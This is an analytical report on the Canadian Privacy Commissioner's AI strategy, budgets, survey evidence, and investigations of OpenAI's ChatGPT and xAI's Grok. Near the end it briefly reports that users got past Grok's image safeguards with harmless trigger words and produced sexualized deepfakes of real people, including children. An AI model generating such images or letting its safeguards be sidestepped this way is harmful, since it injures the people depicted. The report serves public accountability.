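# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's strategic priorities on AI under Philippe Dufresne

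## The Commissioner, his powers and the 2024–2027 plan

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada is an Agent of Parliament, an independent officer who reports to the House of Commons and the Senate rather than a minister. The Commissioner heads the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), which has a staff of about 230 and oversees the two federal privacy laws. Philippe Dufresne, a human rights and constitutional lawyer, has held the post since June 27, 2022. Under him, the OPC adopted a strategic plan for 2024 to 2027 with three priorities, one of which is to address the privacy effects of technological change, especially artificial intelligence (AI). Dufresne argues that protecting privacy earns the trust that useful innovation depends on. He has had limited legal powers, and Bill C-36, a federal bill of June 15, 2026, would move enforcement of private-sector privacy law from his office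 to a new commission.

### Mandate and powers

The Privacy Act, in force since 1983, governs how federal institutions handle personal information. The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) extended the OPC's mandate to the private sector in 2001, and since 2014 the office has also handled parts of Canada's anti-spam law. Both privacy laws are much older than ChatGPT and similar generative AI systems, but Dufresne (2024), in *Making an impact*, a speech to federal privacy staff, said that they are technology neutral and apply to AI. He also wants Parliament to modernize them.

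The Commissioner has strong powers to investigate private companies. Under Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), he may summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and compel an organization to produce records, as a superior court could. He may also enter business premises and copy records there. Alternatively, he may try to settle the complaint through mediation. He then issues a report with findings and recommendations. The report is due within one year of the complaint, according to a judgment from the Facebook litigation in the Federal Court of Appeal's database.

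The Commissioner cannot fine organizations or order them to follow his recommendations, but he can apply pressure. PIPEDA lets him publish what he learns if he considers it in the public interest, and audit an organization if he has reasonable grounds to believe it has broken the rules. Since 2015 he has also been able to sign compliance agreements, in which an organization accepts the terms he considers necessary. In return, he gives up his right to take the same matter to court and must ask the court to suspend any application he has already made. If the organization breaks the agreement, he may ask the Federal Court to order compliance, or he may revive the original case. The individual who complained still has a separate right to a hearing, even when there is an agreement.

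Only the Federal Court can order binding remedies. The complainant or the OPC may, in certain circumstances, apply for a hearing on matters in the Commissioner's report, as the office explains in *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA*. The Court may order the organization to correct its practices and publish a notice of the corrections. It may also award damages, which can include damages for humiliation under the Government of Canada's text.

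Dufresne knew about this gap before he took the job. At his confirmation hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2022), he told MPs that a recommendation which becomes an order only after a court application "really adds time to the process". He shared the concern that the federal commissioner might have less authority than provincial counterparts. He said that a regulator hopes not to use penalties, but that their existence gives its opinions more weight. When a Conservative MP asked whether the commissioner's office should enforce them, he answered that this was up to Parliament.

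### Dufresne's appointment and the three pillars

Dufresne spent 15 years at the Canadian Human Rights Commission, where he became senior general counsel. He was its lead counsel in the First Nations child welfare case, and he told parliamentarians that the case led to the largest settlement of its kind in Canadian history. In 2015 he moved to the House of Commons as Law Clerk and Parliamentary Counsel, the chamber's chief legal officer, and led the legal team that defended the House's power to compel government documents. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he has appeared before the Supreme Court 15 times.

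In his testimony, Dufresne returned to two lessons from the human rights commission. He had concentrated its litigation budget on the cases with the widest effect, and he expected to do the same with privacy complaints if money stayed short. He had also seen pay equity cases produce very large awards, but slowly and only after employees complained. The newer Pay Equity Act is more proactive, and he wanted a privacy regulator to combine both approaches, handling complaints where necessary but also offering advice, conducting audits and contacting companies early.

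The House committee questioned Dufresne for about an hour on June 13 before recommending his confirmation (North Shore News, *Watchdog nominee Philippe Dufresne stresses privacy as a fundamental right*, 2022). The Senate heard him the next day. Both Houses must approve a Privacy Commissioner by resolution, and they approved him unanimously (Prime Minister of Canada, 2022). His seven-year term runs to June 2029, two years beyond the end of the strategic plan.

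At both hearings he presented a vision with three parts, which he later called pillars. He told the House committee that privacy is a fundamental right, that protecting it serves the public interest and helps Canada to innovate and compete, and that it speeds up the growth of Canadians' trust, both in institutions and in the digital economy. The OPC has kept the pillars almost unchanged since, though the third now refers to Canadians' participation "as digital citizens" instead of the digital economy.

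The first pillar has the most direct legal consequences. Dufresne traced the right to privacy to the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1997 Supreme Court case *Dagg*, and said that people now need protection from the market as well as from the state. He concluded that privacy law cannot rest on consent alone. He said it should forbid some uses of personal information even when people agree to them, and allow a narrow set of socially beneficial uses when getting consent is impractical. He admitted to senators that he often does not understand the terms of the apps on his phone, and said it was therefore unrealistic to expect people without legal training to do better.

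In the hearing published as the Senate of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner* (2022), Dufresne rejected the idea that privacy and innovation are "a zero-sum game". He also said that only 38% of Canadians in the OPC's surveys felt that businesses respected their privacy rights, and he endorsed the office's goal of raising that to about 90%.

AI was a small part of this. Dufresne told MPs that people should be able to understand decisions made by algorithms and, ideally, to challenge them, and he mentioned the risk of profiling. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. When Dufresne presented his strategic plan to federal privacy staff in January 2024, he said generative AI had been at the forefront of the privacy conversation since that release.

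### The strategic plan

The OPC published the plan on January 22, 2024, and invited comments until March 31 on how to carry it out. Its first priority is to protect and promote privacy "with maximum impact", which in practice means making better use of data, partnerships and scarce staff, and preparing for a new privacy law. The second is to address and advocate for privacy in a time of technological change. The third is to champion children's privacy rights.

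AI belongs mainly to the second priority, for which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Strategic Plan 2024-2027* (2024) contains four initiatives. One concerns internal awareness and alignment. Staff are to learn more about AI and share what they find, for example through dedicated working groups, so that investigators and policy advisers act on the same understanding of a technology. Another is to build technical capacity, through training, staff exchanges and internal "Tech alerts", and by recruiting through the federal government's digital talent service. An office of this size cannot hope to match the expertise of AI developers, and the plan's third initiative, outside partnerships, partly answers that problem: the OPC wants a wider network of technology companies, business groups, civil society experts and academics, and proposes to work with universities that already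 run privacy-by-design projects. (Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a product from the start instead of adding it later.)

The remaining initiative, concrete privacy standards for existing and emerging technologies, comes closest to specific guidance for companies. The OPC undertakes to define and promote standards in practical forms such as templates and model contract clauses. It also intends to spread them through its ordinary work, by making specific recommendations in investigations and advising on privacy impact assessments, in which institutions document a project's privacy risks and how they will reduce them. The office cannot impose a standard on anyone under PIPEDA, so adoption depends a good deal on whether companies come to see good standards as a competitive advantage, as it hopes they will.

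As part of this priority, the OPC also aims to adopt new technology itself. Dufresne told federal privacy staff that his office could then serve as a model of how to use technology without risking privacy. He also asked them to consult the office early when their departments considered generative AI tools.

The expected outcomes of the OPC's AI priority are modest: timely and consistent guidance, advice and compliance work; a greater ability to anticipate, evaluate and respond quickly to privacy problems in new technologies; and partnerships that complement the office's own capacity. Because these all describe the OPC itself, it could achieve them without any AI company changing how it handles personal information. By contrast, the office expects its first priority to increase compliance in the areas that matter most for privacy, and its third to bring positive changes among organizations,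 parents and young people.

The plan also allowed for the possibility that law reform would fail and funding would fall short. Parliament was then considering Bill C-27, a 2022 bill on private-sector privacy and AI. The OPC proposed an internal task force to prepare for the new law, but also committed to keep innovating within existing law if reform failed. That was prudent, because the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The office also said that its funding was too low to deliver its full mandate as it would like, that the review of data breach reports in particular remained underfunded, and that it would face difficult choices.

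### Money and targets

Federal bodies present their spending and performance targets to Parliament each year in a departmental plan. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) has issued three that cover the strategy's period: the *2024-25 Departmental plan*, the *2025-26 Departmental Plan* (2025) and the *2026-27 Departmental Plan* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Planned spending | Planned staff (full-time equivalents) | Performance indicators | Indicators specific to AI |
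|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $34.0 million | 221 | 11 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | $38.4 million | 237 | 11 | 0 |
| 2026–27 | $37.6 million | 231 | 10 | 0 |

The AI priority has no measurable target of its own in any of these years. It also has no published budget, because the OPC divides its spending only between privacy work as a whole and internal services. In its strategic plan, the office left measures of progress to its annual business plans, so it may track AI work internally, but Parliament cannot use the departmental plans to hold it to an AI target.

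The spending totals are less steady than they look, because much of the growth came from temporary money in the 2023 federal budget. That money was partly for clearing old complaints and examining data breaches, and partly for preparing for the law proposed in Bill C-27. The backlog funding has ended. The 2026–27 figure still includes the preparation money, although the OPC had not met the conditions for it when it wrote the plan, and the office expects its funding figures to change. A year earlier, it had projected only $32.4 million and 207 staff for 2026–27.

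In *Vision, mission, raison d'être and operating context*, the OPC reported that it had received almost twice as many complaints in one year as its average for the previous two. It mentioned, among other developments, that AI-enabled search can make people more aware of their privacy rights. The OPC also has a new, unfunded duty to review codes of practice under the law on money laundering. Dufresne responded with a reorganization that cut executive positions by 10% and is meant to replace some full investigations with quicker methods, such as proactive compliance agreements.

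The departmental plans present AI work as a list of activities. For 2025–26, the OPC promised to implement an internal AI strategy, survey model contract clauses in other jurisdictions, and research "AI remedies", meaning what it could reasonably ask of a company whose AI system breaks privacy law. For 2026–27, it promised a draft guide on predictive AI for public consultation and improvements to its own AI tool. The guide would count toward a general target of at least five new or updated pieces of guidance for organizations, but the OPC could also meet that target with five documents on other priority issues.

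In 2026–27 the office also replaced most of its indicators. It dropped the surveys of whether Canadians feel that businesses and the federal government respect their privacy, which were its closest measure of the trust in Dufresne's third pillar. The share who felt that businesses respect their privacy was 45% in 2020–21 and 39% in 2022–23, against a target of 90% whose deadline the OPC had already moved from 2025 to 2027. There is a fair case for the change, since public opinion about business depends on many things a small regulator cannot control, and Dufresne says the new indicators will let the office report its performance more clearly. They mostly measure the OPC's own output and speed, with targets such as 50 proactive enforcement or remedial actions a year and 75% of investigations closed within service standards.

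The loss of figures on how many of the OPC's formal recommendations departments and organizations carried out is harder to justify. The share was 82% in 2023–24, down from 86% the year before and short of a 90% target. Because the OPC can recommend but not order, this was the most direct published evidence of whether departments and organizations heeded it.

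## Dufresne's case that privacy makes AI innovation trustworthy

The strategic plan lists what the OPC will do about AI, and Dufresne's speeches explain why he thinks this work helps innovation as well as privacy. His argument starts from the premise that "AI is fueled by the massive collection of data, including personal information" (Dufresne, 2026, *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Venice Privacy Symposium*). People who distrust a company can keep their information from it. In *Building trust*, a speech in Victoria that March, Dufresne (2026) said that Canadians are already refusing to provide information, changing privacy settings, deleting accounts and leaving companies that have had a data breach.

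Dufresne argues that if a company builds privacy into its product and explains clearly what it does with people's data, they will gain confidence and use the product. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025), whose meeting he hosted, said that "where trust exists, innovation is embraced". Dufresne also often quotes the motto of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that "adoption moves at the speed of trust". He argues that companies that are careful with privacy will gain a competitive advantage as consumers come to care more about it. He concludes, as he has said since his confirmation hearings, that privacy and innovation are not a zero-sum game.

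Dufresne also makes two arguments that depend less on consumers. First, he told Solomon in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada consultation* (2025) that privacy-enhancing technologies, which keep individuals' details confidential while others use the data, can give AI developers access to better training data. Second, he noted in *Keynote remarks by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), a May speech in Toronto, that Canadian businesses had been slow to adopt AI. He linked this to a survey by the consultancy PwC Canada in which 61% of businesses called unclear or changing legal requirements a major challenge for implementing AI. On this view, clearer privacy law would give businesses more confidence to invest.

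### What he wants from the law

The OPC set out the legal side of this case in its April 2023 submission on Bill C-27. The bill contained a new private-sector privacy law, a tribunal to review the Commissioner's decisions and impose fines, and an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Three of the submission's 15 recommendations bear most directly on AI (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2023).

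The OPC wanted the law to recognize privacy as a fundamental right. The English preamble mentioned only privacy "interests", while the French version used the word for rights. The OPC thought the weaker English wording could cause problems when courts weighed privacy against economic interests.

It also wanted to require privacy by design, and privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities such as using AI to decide who gets a job offer or a loan. This would have filled a gap in the AI act, which required those responsible for high-impact systems to assess the risk of harm but left privacy out of its definition of harm.

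The third recommendation was that organizations should explain, on request, every prediction, recommendation, decision or profile that an automated system makes about a person. The bill limited this duty to cases with a "significant impact", and the OPC expected that limit to exclude online advertising and personalized news feeds. The OPC also repeated earlier advice that people should have a right to contest automated decisions.

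In a news release that May, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) quoted Dufresne calling the bill "a step in the right direction". The bill lapsed in January 2025, along with the AI act. By October, the government was planning new privacy legislation modelled on parts of the old bill, and Dufresne supported the idea. Bill C-36 followed in June 2026.

Between those dates, on February 2, 2026, Dufresne testified before the House ethics committee for its study of AI. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, Dufresne (2026) repeated the first two recommendations and said that because personal information is at the heart of AI, privacy legislation should be "at the heart of AI regulation".

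The conclusion does not follow as directly as Dufresne suggests, because a law can govern one of a technology's main inputs without being the best way to control its effects. Two Liberal MPs raised similar problems at the hearing.

Abdelhaq Sari asked about the "black box" problem, which is that the neural networks modern AI relies on do not show how they reach a decision. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, Dufresne answered that he had recommended more transparency and that his office had sponsored an international resolution on human oversight of AI decisions, which he called "somewhat of a response". Sari objected that the opacity is part of how the technology works. Dufresne agreed that some organizations say they do not know how their systems reached a decision, and said the law must therefore change.

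A human reviewer can overturn a bad AI decision, but may be no better able than anyone else to say why the system made it. A duty to explain goes further, but a company cannot meet it without knowing why the system made the decision. Dufresne did not say whether such a company should have to stop using AI for those decisions.

Linda Lapointe asked Dufresne about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the previous hour, other witnesses had given the committee alarming warnings, and one wanted immediate negotiations on an international treaty. According to openparliament.ca, Dufresne said these discussions were important and that he had invited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to share such concerns with the G7 privacy authorities. He added that not everyone is pessimistic, and that privacy, transparency, human oversight, consent and legitimate purposes could make the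 feared outcome "far less likely".

Human oversight is clearly relevant to that fear, but consent is only weakly linked to it, because a company could obtain all its training data lawfully and still build a system that nobody can control. Dufresne seems open to other safeguards. In Victoria a month later, he quoted Max Tegmark, one of the same witnesses, in favour of basic safety standards that companies would have to meet before selling powerful AI systems.

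### Does concern about privacy change what people do?

Dufresne's main evidence is a telephone survey conducted by the research firm Phoenix SPI for the OPC in February and March 2025. Phoenix dialled random numbers and surveyed 1,500 people aged 16 and over. The margin of error was 2.5 percentage points, but the response rate was only 4%. Phoenix weighted the answers by region, age and gender, but this does not establish whether people who agree to a 19-minute survey feel differently about privacy from those who decline.

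The best-known result is the 83% of respondents who expressed some degree of concern about privacy in connection with AI tools. Respondents chose a number from 1 to 7, and Phoenix counted everything from 3 upward as concern, including a 3, which is below the midpoint. The full results in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2024-2025 Public Opinion Research on Privacy Issues* (2025) give a more useful picture:

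| Concern about privacy when using | Not concerned (1–2) | Somewhat concerned (3–5) | Concerned (6) | Extremely concerned (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 14% | 34% | 15% | 34% |
| Social media | 12% | 39% | 16% | 32% |
| Smartphones | 14% | 46% | 19% | 21% |

About half of respondents (49%) rated their concern about AI tools a 6 or 7. But by the measure that produces the 83% figure, slightly more Canadians (86%) are concerned about their smartphones, so people evidently keep using technology that concerns them this much. The share who are extremely concerned differs much more between AI and smartphones.

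In the same survey, 78% of respondents said they had refused to give an organization personal information because of privacy concerns, 52% had deleted or stopped using an account, and 41% had stopped doing business with a company after a breach. Those who were very concerned about privacy were more likely to report each of these actions. However, the actions were self-reported and could have happened at any time, and none of the questions was about AI.

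Age complicates the pattern, because people aged 65 and over were much more likely than those under 25 to be highly concerned about privacy (56% against 29%), but less likely than younger Canadians to have taken any of the protective steps. One plausible reason is difficulty, since 53% of respondents found it hard to change their privacy settings, while most of the youngest found it easy. Others may have stopped trying, as Dufresne's Toronto speech suggests. He cited a youth assembly on AI where several participants said they had "given up on data privacy" by age fourteen. People who distrust companies but use their products anyway are a serious problem for the theory.

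The claim about competitive advantage has a similar weakness, because customers can reward careful companies only if they can identify them. In the OPC's survey, 71% found privacy policies difficult to understand, and 67% often did not know where their information went after they shared it online. Dufresne told the ethics committee that company lawyers sometimes struggle to persuade management to pay for privacy programs that bring no regulatory protection. These difficulties are a good argument for legal requirements, including clearer information for customers, but they suggest that the market alone does not reward privacy very reliably.

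### Does trust drive adoption?

Business use of AI more than doubled in two years, according to the OPC's 2025–26 annual report, as cited in a law-firm newsletter (Bettio, 2026). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *2025-2026 Survey of Canadian businesses on privacy-related issues* (2026) reports that 16% of 800 companies used AI in their operations in early 2026, up from 6% in the previous survey. This growth seems at odds with the claim that adoption moves at the speed of trust, which implies that adoption should be slow where trust is low.

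Some of that increase may come from a change in the sample. For the latest survey, the OPC included only companies that sell directly to consumers and collect their personal information, and it left out sectors such as manufacturing and construction. According to the survey report, this change may affect comparisons with earlier years. The ten-point rise is well outside the 3.5-point margin of error, but the data don't show how much of it came from the new sample.

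If most of the growth in adoption is real, it happened without a clear rise in trust. The share of Canadians who felt that businesses respect their privacy was 40% in 2025, barely changed since 2022–23. Trust in "Big Tech" to protect personal information fell from 34% to 28%. This shows that adoption can grow quickly while most people remain wary, but it does not refute Dufresne, since adoption might have grown faster with more trust, and 16% is still low.

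How companies use AI may help explain this. Among those that used it, 45% used it for research and drafting documents, and only 15% for customer service or chatbots. Of all the companies surveyed, 2% used customers' information to train an AI system. Customers do not see much of this activity, so their trust may have little influence on it. Trust probably matters more for products that people choose for themselves, but the OPC's business survey does not measure that.

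The evidence on legal uncertainty is also mixed. PwC's finding supports clear rules, but clear rules could be lenient or strict. In the OPC's survey, companies chose between pairs of possible resources. They picked guidance on AI and other emerging technologies 25% of the time, less often than any of the other ten options. Step-by-step compliance guides came first, at 65%. Most of these companies do not use AI, so the result may not apply to those that do.

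The survey also offers little support for the claim that privacy law stifles innovation. Of the companies that had taken steps to comply with existing privacy laws, 58% found it very easy and 5% very difficult. Only 11% of all companies put their annual compliance costs at $10,000 or more, although almost a third could not give an estimate. These answers come from consumer businesses in general, so they are weak evidence of the costs for companies that develop AI.

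A better test would compare places with stronger and weaker privacy rules. Neither Dufresne's speeches nor the G7 statement includes such a comparison, but the OPC's own surveys allow a rough one. In Quebec, which has a private-sector law that the OPC counts among modern privacy laws, 49% of residents felt that businesses respect their privacy, against 40% nationally, which fits the theory. But fewer Quebec companies found compliance very easy (43%), and AI use was higher in Ontario and western Canada than in the rest of the country. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that stronger privacy law speeds up adoption. It also can't establish a cause, because Quebecers trust the federal government more than other Canadians do and the provinces' economies differ.

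### When protection has a cost

Some protections, such as consent requirements, take useful data away from developers or slow them down. In the 2025 survey, 88% of Canadians had at least some concern about AI systems being trained on their personal information. If everyone could refuse, many probably would, and refusals would vary by age, since strong concern ranged from 28% of people aged 16 to 24 to 65% of those aged 55 and over. A medical AI system trained only on volunteers' records might therefore have too little data on older patients and serve them worse.

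Dufresne accepts that companies may sometimes need exceptions to consent requirements when developing AI internally, as long as they protect people's rights in proportionate ways. He also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products with a regulator's help. In 2023, his office wanted to require impact assessments only for high-risk activities, because requiring them for everything could overburden smaller businesses. These are sensible ways to make protecting privacy less burdensome, but by supporting them Dufresne concedes that it does burden companies.

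The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities went too far when they wrote that "there will always be" a practical way to achieve technology's promise while respecting privacy. The OPC was more candid in its submission on Bill C-27, where it said that commercial aims and privacy can usually coexist, but that privacy rights "should prevail" in the rare cases of unavoidable conflict. It also asked Parliament to limit one exception for sharing data without consent to scholarly research, which would have kept some information from commercial researchers. This position is more defensible than the slogan about zero-sum games because the OPC accepts that protecting privacy will sometimes involve a loss and says who should bear it.

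### AI harms that do not depend on personal information

An AI system can put people out of work or help an attacker break into a computer network without misusing anyone's personal information. It can also discriminate against people whose data it never processed. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024) acknowledged this last problem, but treated it as another reason data protection is critical. That is only partly convincing. A lender's model might learn from other people's records to treat residents of one neighbourhood as bad risks. A new applicant from there has no control over those records, and the people in them may all have given consent.

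The authorities' better argument is that privacy regulators already apply principles that broader AI rules also need, such as fairness, accountability, transparency and security. These regulators also have experience with how companies develop and use AI. The authorities asked governments to give privacy regulators more resources, so their statement was partly a case for their own role. But they also called for cooperation with competition, consumer protection and other authorities.

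Dufresne takes a similar position on specifics. Asked at the February hearing about AI replacing workers, he said that job protection was "slightly outside the scope" of his mandate. In 2023, his office welcomed the proposed AI act and asked for the power to work with the AI and Data Commissioner that the act would have created. He therefore seems to want privacy law to be a central part of AI regulation alongside other laws. This matters because a separate AI law can easily leave privacy out, as the flaw in the act's definition of harm shows.

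### A right or a selling point

Defending privacy on economic grounds is also risky. If privacy matters because it increases adoption, the case for it weakens whenever adoption grows without it, as may now be happening. A company whose young users have given up on privacy would have little commercial reason to protect them.

Dufresne's case is only partly economic. In Venice, he called privacy a precondition for other freedoms and a "keystone right for democracy". The OPC's 2023 submission also pointed out that the Supreme Court of Canada treats laws protecting personal information as quasi-constitutional. On this view, the right to privacy does not depend on its economic benefits.

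His office has not always put the two arguments in that order. Even in 2023, it told Parliament that stronger recognition of the right was necessary to build consumer confidence and support economic growth. Its October 2025 submission on AI strategy repeated that passage almost word for word but left out the sentence saying that privacy should prevail in an unavoidable conflict. The omission may mean little in a short document written for an economic department. But that sentence was the one that treated the right as more than an economic benefit, and the minister who received the submission was responsible for both AI and privacy reform.

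## What the office has done about AI

ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the OPC's 2022–23 reporting year ended. Four days later, on April 4, 2023, the office announced an investigation of OpenAI, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI innovation meets privacy regulation*. AI then became more prominent in the office's annual reports. The 2024–25 report, *Prioritizing privacy in a data-driven world*, listed generative AI as one of three top trends, alongside data breaches and children's privacy. The next report was titled *Championing privacy in the age of AI* (2026).

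The report contains less about AI than its title suggests. Its featured theme for 2025–26 was children's privacy, and none of the completed private-sector investigations it covered centred on generative AI. The OPC finished its two big AI cases, on OpenAI and the chatbot Grok, in the ten weeks after the reporting year ended.

| Fiscal year (April to March) | AI milestones | PIPEDA complaints accepted | Privacy Act complaints accepted |
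|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | ChatGPT appears | 454 | 1,241 |
| 2023–24 | OpenAI investigation opens; generative AI principles; strategic plan | 446 | 1,113 |
| 2024–25 | LinkedIn pauses AI training; OPC reorganization begins | 446 | 1,279 |
| 2025–26 | OPC pilots its own AI tool; Grok investigation opens | 920 | 2,172 |

### Standards and capacity

In December 2023, shortly before the strategic plan, Dufresne and his provincial and territorial counterparts issued what is now the OPC's main AI standard, a set of joint principles for "responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies". The principles are meant for organizations that develop, provide or use these technologies. The OPC still refers companies to the principles, most recently in its *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI's ChatGPT*.

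Since then the office has mostly produced guidance on related subjects. It published tips for people who use chatbots in May 2025 and guidance on biometrics, such as facial recognition, that August. In February 2026 it added "neural data" to the kinds of information it generally considers sensitive. The plan also mentioned templates and model contract clauses, but the 2025–26 annual report lists none for AI. A guide to predictive AI is due only as a draft in 2026–27. The office therefore has more left to do on standards than on the plan's other AI initiatives.

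The office has kept its promise to use new technology itself. In the fall of 2025 it began piloting PrivIA, an internal AI service, with its staff. The annual report has no figures on how much time PrivIA saves or how accurate it is.

The reorganization that Dufresne launched in January 2025 probably matters more. It put early engagement and formal investigation in one branch, so staff can choose the lightest method likely to work. The methods range from a public statement or a call to a company up to a compliance agreement or a full investigation.

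The OPC's handling of LinkedIn is the best example of this approach. The OPC contacted the company after media reports that it had started training AI models on members' personal information without notifying them first. LinkedIn paused the practice for Canadian members, which Dufresne welcomed in December 2024, and resumed it in November 2025 with new protections. It notified Canadian members in advance, let them opt out, and used technology to limit the personal information in its training data. The OPC achieved this in about a year without a formal finding, but LinkedIn could still use the data of members who missed the notice by default, and nobody ruled on whether an opt-out was enough under PIPEDA.

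Other early engagements achieved less. The OPC approached the car-parts maker Magna about the cameras on its self-driving delivery vehicles in Toronto, and learned that the pilot had already ended. The OPC gave Magna advice in case the company ran another pilot.

The OPC has advised federal institutions on more consequential uses of AI. Veterans Affairs Canada consulted it about a pilot in which generative AI summarizes medical and service records to help staff decide disability claims. The office recommended a privacy impact assessment and more public communication about the use of AI. Federal institutions sent it 181 privacy impact assessments in 2025–26, up 31%, but new advisory consultations with them fell from 108 to 58. The office opened only 11 advisory engagements with companies that year, very few for a strategy that depends on reaching companies early.

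### Partnerships

The OPC helped found the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum in 2023 with the Competition Bureau and the federal broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. The Copyright Board joined in 2024. Dufresne chaired the forum for a year from May 2024 and focused it on synthetic media (AI-generated images, video, audio or text). In the forum's September 2025 paper, the OPC examined whether synthetic media can count as personal information. Nine months later, in the Grok case, the office concluded that they can, and it used the forum's definition of a deepfake.

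In September 2025, Dufresne became chair of the Global Privacy Assembly, which brings together more than 130 privacy authorities. That month the assembly adopted the resolution on human oversight that he later cited to MPs. The OPC wrote the resolution, and 12 other authorities co-sponsored it. In February 2026, Dufresne and 60 counterparts issued a joint statement on AI-generated images of real people. A resolution on AI in health care followed in October 2026. These texts give companies a consistent message across borders but do not bind them.

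There is less evidence that the OPC has built the wider network of outside experts that the plan promised. It meets start-up incubators and funds outside research, but its research program is worth at most $500,000 a year, and the program's last two themes were smart devices and online gaming.

### A doubled workload

The OPC has to divide its staff between this work and ordinary complaints. In 2025–26 it received 3,044 complaints under PIPEDA, up 109% from 1,458, and 3,146 under the Privacy Act, up 62%.

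The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) has not established why PIPEDA complaints doubled. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada's annual report highlights actions taken* (2026) again lists AI-enhanced search, which makes the OPC's complaint process easier to reach, as one of several likely factors. If so, AI is helping people find the OPC, whatever they are complaining about. The growth spread across several sectors, and the figures are not evidence that AI companies are violating privacy twice as often.

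The new complaints do not seem to be mostly hopeless. The OPC accepted only three in ten of the PIPEDA complaints it received, but the 920 it accepted were about double the previous year's 446. It took 66 days on average to process files, against a standard of 28, and it expects the higher volume to last. It closed 302 PIPEDA complaints through early resolution, without a full investigation. Planned staffing is almost flat, so the office will need many more such shortcuts to keep staff free for complex AI cases.

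### The OpenAI investigation

Dufresne opened the OpenAI case in response to a complaint, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. The privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, provinces with their own private-sector privacy laws, joined him. They investigated whether OpenAI had handled Canadians' personal information lawfully when it built and ran ChatGPT. They examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used at the time.

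The four regulators published their conclusions on May 6, 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). They accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far too much data. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums. These sites can contain people's health conditions and political views, information about children, and false statements about others.

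OpenAI argued that it had implied consent to use this material, but the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators disagreed. Companies generally need express consent for sensitive information, or for uses that people would not reasonably expect. Few people who posted on a forum before 2022 would have expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot. The regulators reached the same conclusion about users' conversations with ChatGPT, which human trainers might read.

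They also found that OpenAI had not tested how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals before releasing it. All four regulators found that the company had launched without a final policy on how long to keep personal information, and had given people inadequate ways to see, correct or delete it. OpenAI said that it cannot feasibly remove one person's details from a trained model, so it blocks them from ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training data. It does this only if it can verify that the information is about the person who asked, which may be impossible for someone with a common name.

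OpenAI rejected most of the findings but changed a good deal. It had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. For newer models it built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also adopted retention rules and added a web search feature that lets users check sources. It then promised further steps, including:

- within three months, a notice to people who use ChatGPT without an account that their chats may train its models;
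- within six months, clearer exports of users' data, and a test of extra protection for the children of public figures;
- quarterly progress reports to the regulators until it has met every commitment.

The regulators agreed on most of the facts and divided over whether these measures were enough.

| Regulator | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (OPC) | Violations found; conditionally resolved | The measures will greatly reduce the remaining risk |
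| British Columbia and Alberta | Violations found; unresolved | OpenAI did not and cannot get consent for scraped data |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention | OpenAI must do more to comply with Quebec's law |

The OPC called its reading of PIPEDA "pragmatic and flexible". It reasoned that the filter reduces the sensitive data in training, that OpenAI has withdrawn the offending models, and that the public now knows more about how companies train AI. The last reason is the weakest, because if people's expectations adjust to a practice while regulators investigate it, a company gains from starting early and waiting. OpenAI's new transparency measures partly address this problem, but they are more likely to reach people who use ChatGPT or follow the news than people who only appear in its training data.

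Teresa Scassa (2026), a Canadian law professor, makes a related criticism in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*. She thinks the OPC stretched implied consent to serve the purpose of "legitimate interests", a European rule that lets companies use data without consent under explicit safeguards. She blames the law more than the Commissioner, and values the negotiated result, which probably avoided litigation. But she also notes that Quebec, the only one of the four jurisdictions with a recently modernized law, was among the hardest on OpenAI. Some will conclude that modern laws protect people better, and others that Quebec's law is too strict.

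Dufresne could not fine OpenAI or order it to keep its promises. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026), he said his office would keep monitoring the company. Quebec's regulator, by contrast, said it might still issue orders.

### The Grok investigation

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a sister company of X Corp., which runs the social network X. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let X users edit other people's pictures. Users soon found that they could get around its safeguards with harmless words such as "floss", and they began making sexualized deepfakes of real people, mainly women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. X Corp. told the OPC that it had removed 126 posts after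 reports from users in Canada. The OPC took no position on the total.

On January 15, 2026, Dufresne expanded an investigation of X Corp. and opened another into xAI, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026). This time his office worked without the provinces. It asked whether the companies had valid consent to use people's images in this way, and whether a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

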